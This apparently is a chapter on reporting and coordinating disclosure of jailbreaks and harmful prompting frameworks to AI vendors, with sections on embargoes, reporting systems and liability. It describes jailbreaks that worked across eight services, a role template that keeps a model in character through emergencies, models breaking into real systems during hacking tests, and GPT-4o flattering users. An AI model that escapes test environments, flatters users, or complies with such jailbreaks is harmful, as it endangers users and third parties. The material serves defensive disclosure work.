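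Reports about instruction files for agents have a better chance of being accepted. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports that one of its agents did something potentially harmful, provided the harm is plausible and material. A report about an AGENTS.md file that leads an agent to delete a company's only database might therefore qualify. It probably wouldn't count as prompt injection because the user added the file on purpose, and OpenAI defines prompt injection as an attacker's text hijacking a victim's agent.

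The author can strengthen the case that the model is partly at fault by testing the same template on other models. If three vendors' models leave the role and tell the user to call an ambulance, the fourth vendor can't easily argue that its model had no better option. The author can also test reworded versions of the template. If several cause the same failure, the problem is unlikely to come from the wording of one sentence, and a filter that recognises only the original text won't solve it.

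An author may also find a problem in a product that uses another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies with such products either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they use. An author who doesn't know which model a coding tool runs should contact the tool's vendor first and ask.

### What to put in the report

Vendors receive many worthless reports, so the first few lines of a report need to show that the problem is real. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its reward programme for open-source software in October 2026, after a surge of automated reports, many of them invalid. Anthropic's bug bounty requires a working demonstration, and the company may close AI-generated reports that are mistaken or theoretical.

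A good opening states how the model behaves with and without the framework. Using the invented results given earlier for Model B, an author might write, "With the attached template as the system prompt, Model B gave harmful answers to 61 of 179 test requests, compared with 9 of 179 without it." The author can then add details recorded during testing, such as the model's version, the date and the settings, so that the vendor's staff can repeat the test and see whether a later change to the model has already fixed the problem.

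The report should also identify one or two requests that reliably produce harmful answers. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time, and several other vendors exclude flaws they can't reproduce. An overall rate of 34%, like Model B's, doesn't show how often any single request produces a harmful answer. If one request does so in 17 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97%, so the true rate is very probably above half. With 12 of 20, the interval is about 36% to 81%, and the author would need more attempts to tell whether the true rate is above half. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists, which is another reason to repeat a few requests instead of the whole test set.

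The vendor needs the framework's exact text but seldom needs the harmful answers, because its staff can produce them by repeating the test. A short description or a redacted extract is enough to show how serious they are. Sending full instructions for a weapon would put a dangerous document in an inbox that many employees may be able to read. If the test requests come from a published set, the author can cite them by number. If the framework is itself a dangerous jailbreak, the author should first describe the problem without the text and ask for a secure way to send it.

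Finally, the author should say whether the framework is already public, whether other vendors' models are affected, and what they would like to publish and when. Anthropic's legal promise doesn't cover reports that involve threats or extortion, so it is safer to present the publication date as a proposal and keep it separate from any question of payment. The author can suggest a remedy, such as training the model to leave a role when a user describes an emergency, and ask the vendor to confirm when it has made a change. The author can then retest with the original framework and a reworded version, in case the vendor blocked only the original wording.

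## Notifying every affected vendor

A private report can lead one vendor to fix its model, but the same framework may also weaken several competitors' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass the reports they receive on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The framework's author therefore usually has to tell each vendor or find an organisation that will.

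### How software security handles a shared flaw

Software companies often build the same free component into their products, so one flaw in a component such as Log4j can expose many companies' customers. If one company fixes its product and announces the flaw immediately, attackers can use the announcement against the customers of companies that are still working on a fix.

Coordinated disclosure avoids this by informing the affected companies before the public. Someone who finds a shared flaw can ask a coordinator for help. The coordinator works out which products contain the flaw and tells all their makers at the same time. The companies agree on an embargo, a period during which nobody makes the flaw public, and use it to write and test repairs. When the embargo ends, they release the repairs together, and the coordinator publishes a joint advisory describing the flaw and what users should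 do.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process in which people keep asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until they have nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

Embargoes vary in length. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reports that much of the security community allows 90 days, but that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recommends no set period. FIRST does advise responding quickly if news of the flaw gets out early, according to HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*.

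### Why prompts are harder to coordinate

A software company can check whether its product contains a faulty component, but finding out whether a prompt affects a model requires testing, which gives a rate instead of a yes or no. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports state how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted output, partly to help identify flaws that transfer between models. A coordinator would also have to decide how large an effect justifies telling a vendor.

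Fixes are less certain too. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a vendor may have to retrain a model, change its design or redefine its purpose. A filter is quicker, but the vendor can't promise in an advisory that it will stop a reworded prompt. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they have.

Some vendors never answer, as Barton-Cooper found, so a coordinator may not know whether those vendors are using the embargo to prepare a fix. No embargo is long enough to protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but companies that host such a model should also receive notice because they can add filters.

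An author who plans to notify several vendors should do so before signing a confidentiality agreement with any of them, because the agreement may forbid telling the others.

### Two jailbreaks that affected eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) applied its usual process to jailbreaks in 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two techniques that worked on several vendors' services with almost the same wording. David Kuszmar reported one that relies on a fictional scenario, which affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which reframes the user's question and affected all of these services except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought that their effect on so many services made an attack more likely.

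| Vendor | Date of notice in 2025 | Days before publication on 25 April | Vendor statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | An ordinary jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | No entry | No entry |

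The vendors received notice at different times, and X had about a third as much time to respond as the first five. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of vendors, so readers can't tell whether anyone contacted the company.

DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reporter's example, so they weren't leaked information. It promised to keep improving its protection. The note lists DeepSeek's status for Kuszmar's jailbreak as "Not Affected", although its main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek didn't deny in its reply that the jailbreak worked. It seems to have disputed only what kind of problem it was, and a form designed for software flaws had no suitable category for that answer.

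The six vendors without statements may still have responded to CERT/CC. An earlier note, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), also records no vendor statement from OpenAI, yet its main text quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that the company had mitigated the problem. VU#667211 similarly reports that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services. But it doesn't name them, so Gemini or Claude users couldn't tell from it whether the service they used was now safer.

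The note also leaves out the model versions, the success rates and any test of the fixes. It covers only services, although DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI also release open-weight models that people run themselves. CERT/CC's staff repeated the earlier ChatGPT jailbreak several times and described what happened. The note would have been much more useful if they had done the same for each service in VU#667211, before and after the vendors' changes.

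Even so, CERT/CC contacted at least seven companies on behalf of two people, and no vendor was able to keep the finding secret indefinitely.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to make such notices easier to send. The researchers first surveyed 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only Anthropic's form for security flaws and CERT/CC's form offered all three, and Anthropic's accepts reports only about its own systems.

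The forms also asked for very different information. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, which affects how urgently a vendor needs to act. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

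FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

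The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the reporter named. The reporter can send the file to any of them or download it without sending it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy. Because it accepts any kind of flaw, it could handle reports of a role template that leads a model to give dangerous medical advice, as well as reports of a jailbreak.

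Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, so most of the fields are optional. The nine experts from AI developers worked at Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. None came from SpaceXAI or a Chinese vendor, and the researchers acknowledge that they mainly consulted North American and European organisations.

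Organisations that gave advice on a reporting form have not necessarily agreed to act on the reports. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration in July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also look for the same weakness in products that the reporter never tested.

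The evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from trials of early prototypes, in which security researchers reported real flaws they had already found. The trials exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the developers corrected. The trials didn't measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. For now, an author can use FLARE-AI to write the report and send it to CERT/CC, but should also contact each vendor directly.

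### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Vendors can also warn one another. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attackers and their methods, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It probably wouldn't cover a faulty medical role template.

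In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and other material, and had used the results to improve their safeguards. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) says recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly members fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the information-sharing agreement.

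The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are not members. Of the seven vendors in Barton-Cooper's test, only Anthropic, Google and Meta would have received his template through the Forum. DeepSeek, whose models complied almost every time, would not have received it.

The agreement covers some vendors that need help, since Google's model was much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in FAR.AI's tests. But Grok, made by a company outside the Forum, was even easier to jailbreak.

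Whether a fix by members alone reduces deliberate misuse depends on how capable the other affected models are. Suppose a jailbreak gives an attacker help worth 90 on a member's model and 60 on an outsider's, and the attacker's next best option is worth 20.

| Who fixes the flaw | Best help left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 |
| Only the member | 60 |
| Only the outsider | 90 |
| Both | 20 |

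The member's fix removes 30 units. The outsider's fix then removes another 40, but would have removed none by itself. If the outsider's model were also worth 90, the member's fix alone would remove none either. The Forum's agreement is therefore most useful while its members' models are well ahead of everyone else's. It does not protect an outsider's own users from accidental harm.

The Forum plans to include other AI companies, starting with a trial. Wider membership would help the vendors most in need, but it would also give more people access to working jailbreaks. The Forum could first give outsiders a description of each flaw and the test results for their own models, then send the full prompt once they name a security contact.

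Authors outside the member companies can't submit a report through the agreement, but they can ask a member that receives their report to share it with the others. As a precedent, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

### One testing problem and four announcements

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when companies with the same problem announce it separately. The security company Irregular was testing whether AI models could hack computer systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a setup mistake left them connected to the internet, and in May some of them broke into real companies' systems.

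*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in late July. Anthropic made its part public at the end of that month. OpenAI also acknowledged an incident, and *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covered Meta's disclosure on 6 August. Google did not confirm until 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

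On 7 August, Irregular described the three known cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients had experienced the problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google already knew by then that its model had experienced it too, but the public list of cases remained incomplete for another six weeks.

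Separate announcements also made the cause harder to see. Constantin argues that one badly configured test raises questions about a supplier, rather than about what the models can do, as four companies losing control of four models would. Reports also mixed these incidents with others. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) paired Anthropic's announcement with an earlier breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Martin describes that breach as a separate case in which the models escaped from a closed test environment.

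The problem was in a test environment, so the incident isn't direct evidence about prompts. Irregular also seems to have told all four companies at about the same time, but they had no common publication date or joint advisory. A joint advisory could have named everyone involved, explained the shared cause and helped other organisations check whether a model had entered their systems.

### Choosing an embargo

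In the following example, an author reports a jailbreak to three invented vendors on the same day. Vendor A fixes it in 7 days, Vendor B in 30 days and Vendor C never. If a vendor takes *f* days to fix the flaw and the author publishes the prompt on day *T*, attackers can use the public prompt on that vendor's model for

max(0, *f* − *T*)

days. The vendor's users are at risk without a warning for whichever is shorter, *f* or *T*.

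| When the author publishes | Days the public prompt works on B | Days C's users wait for a warning | Public prompt works on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fix, on day 7 | 23 | 7 | Indefinitely |
| On a fixed date, day 45 | 0 | 45 | Indefinitely |
| On a fixed date, day 90 | 0 | 90 | Indefinitely |
| After every vendor has fixed it | 0 | Forever | Never, because the author never publishes |

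Publishing after the first fix warns everyone quickly, but it puts Vendor B's users at risk while B is still working on the problem. It also lets the fastest vendor set the date for everyone. For the same reason, Vendor A should agree not to announce its own fix on day 7.

If publication waits for every vendor, C can keep the flaw secret by doing nothing, and its users never learn that they should choose another model. Waiting also makes a leak before publication more likely. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone else finds or leaks the prompt, the chance that this has happened is about 7% after 7 days, 36% after 45 and 60% after 90.

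A fixed date is the best of these choices for publishing the results. In the example, moving it from day 45 to day 90 doesn't help A or B and doubles the wait for C's users. A deadline also gives slow vendors a reason to act. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up software repairs, though vendors may respond differently to jailbreaks.

The prompt still works on C's model, so even on day 45 the author should publish only the results, including the fact that C has not fixed the flaw.

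The author should count the embargo from the day the last vendor receives notice. For VU#667211, a 45-day embargo counted from the notice to X would have ended on 23 May, four weeks after CERT/CC published. One short extension is reasonable for a vendor that can show it is close to a fix. If the prompt leaks, the embargo no longer protects anyone, and the author should tell all the vendors and warn the public at once.

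These periods are for jailbreaks, and shouldn't delay a warning to readers whom a framework is harming by accident.

### A proposal for an independent clearinghouse

Individual authors are badly placed to run an embargo among competing companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to do this for them. It would accept reports from users and researchers all year and grade them by a common standard, with outside specialists checking dangerous answers. It would then notify every affected AI company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also store shared data for companies to use in training their filters. After the embargo, it would pay the researcher a reward and help them publish. It would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

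CERT/CC already sends notices and publishes advisories. The clearinghouse would add rewards, a detailed common grading standard and records of how long vendors take, all of which VU#667211 lacked. There is some evidence that independent grading can work. In a trial of the approach Cattell and colleagues proposed, held at the hacker conference DEF CON, hundreds of people reported flaws and an independent panel settled disputes. Real vendors may be less willing to accept a ruling that costs them money or delays a product.

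Participating AI companies would fund the rewards. If each company paid for the jailbreaks found in its own models, it would have a financial reason to want low grades from the clearinghouse. Fixed annual payments into a common fund would remove that incentive, although a large contributor could still threaten to leave. Paying the graders' salaries with public money or grants would weaken that threat.

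The clearinghouse would also have to decide whether to warn companies that don't contribute. Warning them would let them benefit from other companies' contributions, but leaving them out would mainly hurt their users and third parties, who have no say in whether the company joins. The clearinghouse should therefore warn every vendor it can reach.

A collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse needs the prompts to grade them and check fixes. It could delete each prompt after the embargo, but then it couldn't test whether the flaw had returned in a new model. Keeping the prompts encrypted on offline computers would allow later tests with less risk of theft.

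Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. Verification makes sense for people who receive money or see other researchers' findings. But it could deter someone who fears losing an account for breaking a vendor's rules, so the clearinghouse should also accept anonymous reports, without paying for them.

Automatically sending reports to governments makes it harder for vendors to suppress them, but the dispute over Claude Fable 5 gives vendors and researchers a reason to be wary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory duties or penalties. Clear rules on what officials may do with an early report would reduce that fear, but would also limit a government's ability to act in an emergency.

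Published statistics could also discourage vendors from welcoming reports, because a vendor that welcomes them will appear to have more jailbreaks than one that ignores them. The clearinghouse could correct for this by running the same tests on every vendor's model and publishing the results beside the number of reports.

Other organisations are moving into the same area. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown, though they think the programme could help organisations decide which repairs to make first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by those three companies for a safety standards body without government oversight,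 which they hope to launch by early 2027. If that body set the grades for jailbreaks, vendors would still be judging flaws in their own products.

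## Who is responsible: authors, platforms, vendors and users

When a published framework leads to an injury, up to four parties may share responsibility: its author, the platform that hosts it, the vendor whose model gave the harmful answer, and the user who asked for that answer. Reporting the flaw may get it fixed, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the injury or who should pay for it.

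### Four tests of responsibility

Courts often ask whether someone could have foreseen the harm. A person who had no reason to expect an injury is usually not to blame for failing to prevent it. But a single email telling that person about an accident can make the next one foreseeable.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test based on cost in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that person then has a reason to do so. His test builds on a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. Under Hand's formula, someone is careless if they omit a precaution for which

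*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Hand's formula judges one party at a time. Calabresi compared the parties, each of whom has a different *B*.

When someone deliberately misuses a framework, their intent matters most in assigning blame. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak is more to blame than anyone who failed to stop them, but the victim may never find the fraudster or recover any money.

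People who profit from a risky activity have a stronger duty to pay for its accidents. They can spread the cost across all their customers or insure against it. By this principle, vendors that charge for their models have a stronger duty to pay than authors who give their frameworks away.

### The doctor template before and after a warning

The earlier template, which tells a model to play a doctor who never breaks character, is harmless on Model A, where most of its readers use it. On Model C, which 500 readers use, it causes ten extra cases of harm. If each case costs the injured person $2,000, the total loss on Model C is $20,000. As before, all the figures are invented.

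| Who acts | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Tests the template on several models and removes the instruction never to break character | $500 |
| Vendor C | Trains Model C to leave any role when a user describes an emergency | $15,000 |
| Model C's 500 users | Check the template's advice with a pharmacist, at $60 each | $30,000 |

Before anyone reports a problem, the author is the cheapest avoider if this template is the only one with the fault. But if 100 authors have published templates with the same instruction, their tests would cost $50,000 in total, while Vendor C could still protect its users from all of them for $15,000, making it the cheapest avoider. Vendor C also has more reason to foresee the problem, since role-play is a common use of chatbots and it can test its own model more thoroughly than an outsider can. Neither the author nor Vendor C intended the harm, but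 Vendor C earns money from its users, while the author may earn nothing.

The author still bears some responsibility, because a medical template is an obvious risk and $500 is far less than $20,000. Someone writing a lesson-planning template would have had much less reason to spend that money.

Suppose a reader tells the author what happened on Model C. The author no longer has to search for the fault and can correct the template for perhaps $50. Leaving the template unchanged would be hard to defend under either Hand's formula or the foreseeability test. The author should also warn readers and tell Vendor C, because a correction doesn't reach copies of the template. If half of the readers who use Model C work from copies, the correction prevents only five of the ten cases.

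The author's new duty doesn't reduce the vendor's. Model C still has the same weakness, and once the author reports it, Vendor C can foresee the harm too. If the vendor then does nothing, it becomes responsible for accidents the author can't prevent. A user who reads a clear warning about Model C and keeps using the framework on it also shares responsibility, though less if the model came with an employer's software and the user had no alternative.

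### American cases about dangerous books

US courts have decided few cases about anything like a harmful prompt, but they have long ruled on harmful instructions in print. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (9th Cir. 1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, so strict liability for defective products did not apply. It also found that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its facts.

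The judges distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use a compass. They said software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also count as a product.

A prompting framework has features of both a book and software. People can read a role template and judge it for themselves, but many users paste it into a model without reading it closely, and the model then acts on it. An instruction file for a coding agent is even closer to software, because the agent may run the file's commands before anyone has looked at them. *Winter* also concerned only a publisher, so it doesn't settle what the writer of dangerous instructions owes to readers. It is more useful to a platform that hosts other people's templates than to the people who wrote them.

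Advertising claims may carry more legal risk than the text itself. The Beardstown Ladies, an investment club, published a book that overstated the club's returns because of a calculation error. When readers sued in New York, the publisher argued that it had no duty to verify the book's contents and that the First Amendment protected the cover as well as the text, according to FindLaw. The New York court dismissed the case in 2000, but a California appeals court had allowed a similar claim about the cover in 1999. An author who advertises a framework as "safe on every model" after testing only one could therefore be in a weaker position than an author who makes no such promise.

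In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed closely. For the purposes of its summary judgment motion, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, and the publisher settled in 1999, before trial.

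The judges in *Rice* also recognised that free speech might protect someone who merely foresees or knows that criminals could misuse information. An author who publishes a jailbreak with an invitation to commit fraud is therefore much more exposed to liability than a researcher who publishes the same text to warn people. The protection is least certain for an author who knows that a specific prompt is causing injuries and leaves it online without a warning. *Winter* and *Rice* both concerned books that people read, and courts have not settled how far either case applies to text that people give to an AI model.

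### What platforms allow and remove

US law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so most decisions about frameworks depend on the platforms' own rules. In the European Union, a hosting service can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly. That rule seldom covers a jailbreak prompt, because the text is usually legal even if someone could use it for a crime.

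GitHub's rules, which it rewrote in 2021, allow dual-use code, meaning code that can help both attackers and defenders. GitHub assumes that people who post such code have good intentions, and encourages them to describe its dangers and give a contact address. It forbids using the site to support unlawful attacks that are under way. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular copy, usually by requiring people to log in to see it, and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub wrote these rules for malware and software exploits, and it is unclear how they apply to a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice but doesn't damage a computer.

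Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, considers a project's purpose and context when moderating it. It can ask the owner to add a warning or limit access, and can disable the project if that isn't enough. But the site also hosts models that need no jailbreak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Removing a prompt does very little to protect the public if anyone can download such a model from the same site, unless the prompt works on a much more capable model.

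Reddit has no specific rule about jailbreak prompts and relies on its general rules against illegal content and interfering with the site. In 2025 it used the rule against interference to close r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 200,000 followers where some users had discussed how to make sexualised images of real women. The closure also removed discussions of which models were weak, and these could have been useful to defenders.

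In March 2021 a Vietnamese researcher posted code on GitHub that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft had released fixes eight days earlier, but many organisations had not installed them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down within hours. At least ten hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, and another researcher published a working version within days. The removal may have delayed some less skilled attackers, though nobody measured that. Its clearest effect was on GitHub, which was accused of protecting its owner and rewrote its rules after a public consultation.

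For the doctor template, a label would be better than removal. Removal would take the template away from 7,000 readers on Model A to protect 500 on Model C, and copies would remain. A label naming the models on which the template passed its tests would keep it available to the first group and warn the second. Telling Vendor C would help even people who use unlabelled copies, provided that the vendor acts and hosts the model itself. A platform can easily add the label and tell the vendor once someone reports the problem, but it can't be expected to find the fault on its own, since it doesn't know which models its visitors use.

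A platform has a good reason to restrict a serious jailbreak while vendors work on a fix, because a label does not stop an attacker from using it and removal at least forces beginners to look elsewhere. The platform can still leave the test results online.

### Weak safeguards as a choice

Timm and colleagues use their Minimal Standard for Safeguards to answer vendors who might argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable and that the blame belongs to the people who write them. To meet the standard, a vendor must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack built from their 67 techniques can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Because vendors can do this with defences that several competitors already use and have described in public, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that "Security today is a choice,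 not a limit of technology."

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is an American precedent for this argument. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Their owners had not fitted them with working radios, so the crews missed warnings of the weather. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The case for a duty to adopt AI safeguards is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI already use them, while Google and SpaceXAI did much worse in FAR.AI's tests.

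Meeting the standard is still a burden. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and filters also block some legitimate work. Google and SpaceXAI can bear that burden, so the argument applies fully to them. It is weaker for a small company with a less capable model, because *P* × *L* may be low.

The standard does not define "reasonable" or "reliably" exactly, and it omits attacks that adapt to a model's replies. It covers only weapons and cyberattacks, so Vendor C could meet it without fixing the fault that the doctor template exposed. Timm and colleagues themselves say that a model can pass and still be insecure. A failure is more informative because it means the vendor has left out protection that its competitors provide. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for models they buy, which would give vendors a financial reason to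 meet it without a new law.

### The Future of Life Institute's index and Mistral's objection

Open-weight companies received low grades in a broader comparison of vendors, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using evidence from before 4 June 2026. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in three categories.

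| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D− | D− |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F | F |
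| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

Mistral, which the index included for the first time, objected that the method penalises open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argues that businesses using its models can build in whatever controls they need. It also sees a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

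The objection has some merit, but openness can't explain most of Mistral's result. One indicator in the current-harms category measures how well a company protects its safeguards from people who train the model further, which is extremely difficult once anyone can download the model. Even so, Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish open-weight models, did better in that category than Meta and xAI. Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish a safety plan and name the people in charge of it whether its models are open or closed, and the institute's main recommendation to Mistral was to do so.

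Low grades can also reflect missing information, since Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the graders share its concerns. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who was "very disappointed" that a European company came last.

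A framework's author shouldn't use the index to predict how models will respond. Google DeepMind received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet FAR.AI found its model far easier to jailbreak than theirs. The index mostly measures what companies do to manage risks, so it is better evidence of how seriously a vendor takes its duties than of how well its safeguards work.

### What open-weight vendors can do

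Businesses can add their own controls, as Mistral points out, but relying on them to do so shifts the duty to people who may not know they have it. A hospital with a technical team can add filters to an open-weight model, but someone who runs the same model on a laptop probably won't. Casper and colleagues point out that the vendor also can't recall an open-weight model the way OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

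An open-weight vendor therefore has to take most of its precautions before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data. One method described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for keeping whole fields of technical knowledge out of a model. Another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss, and it does little to control simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses a request. It might stop a jailbreak from producing instructions for a biological weapon, but it wouldn't fix the doctor template, because a model needs medical knowledge to answer ordinary health questions.

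Before publishing the model's parameters, the vendor can also test what happens when someone deliberately removes the safeguards, and can offer the model as a hosted service for a trial period. If the doctor template causes harm during the trial, the vendor can still correct the model for everyone. Under Calabresi's test, the vendor can act most cheaply before release. Afterwards, it can only warn people, improve its next version and help hosting companies add filters.

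Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies in different countries modify the same open-weight model before it reaches a user, because any of them may have weakened its safeguards. If responsibility falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, it arguably falls more on a company that trains away a model's refusals and sells the result than on the company that released the original.

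### European law on vendors

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to document their general-purpose models. It adds stricter duties for the largest models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Vendors must test these models against attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Free, open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, but the stricter duties still apply to the largest ones. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine vendors up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

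These duties nearly make it illegal to ignore universal jailbreaks in a leading model. They are less likely to cover a template that injures a few people. An author who only writes prompts is not a model provider and has none of these duties.

Someone injured by a faulty answer is more likely to rely on the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work.

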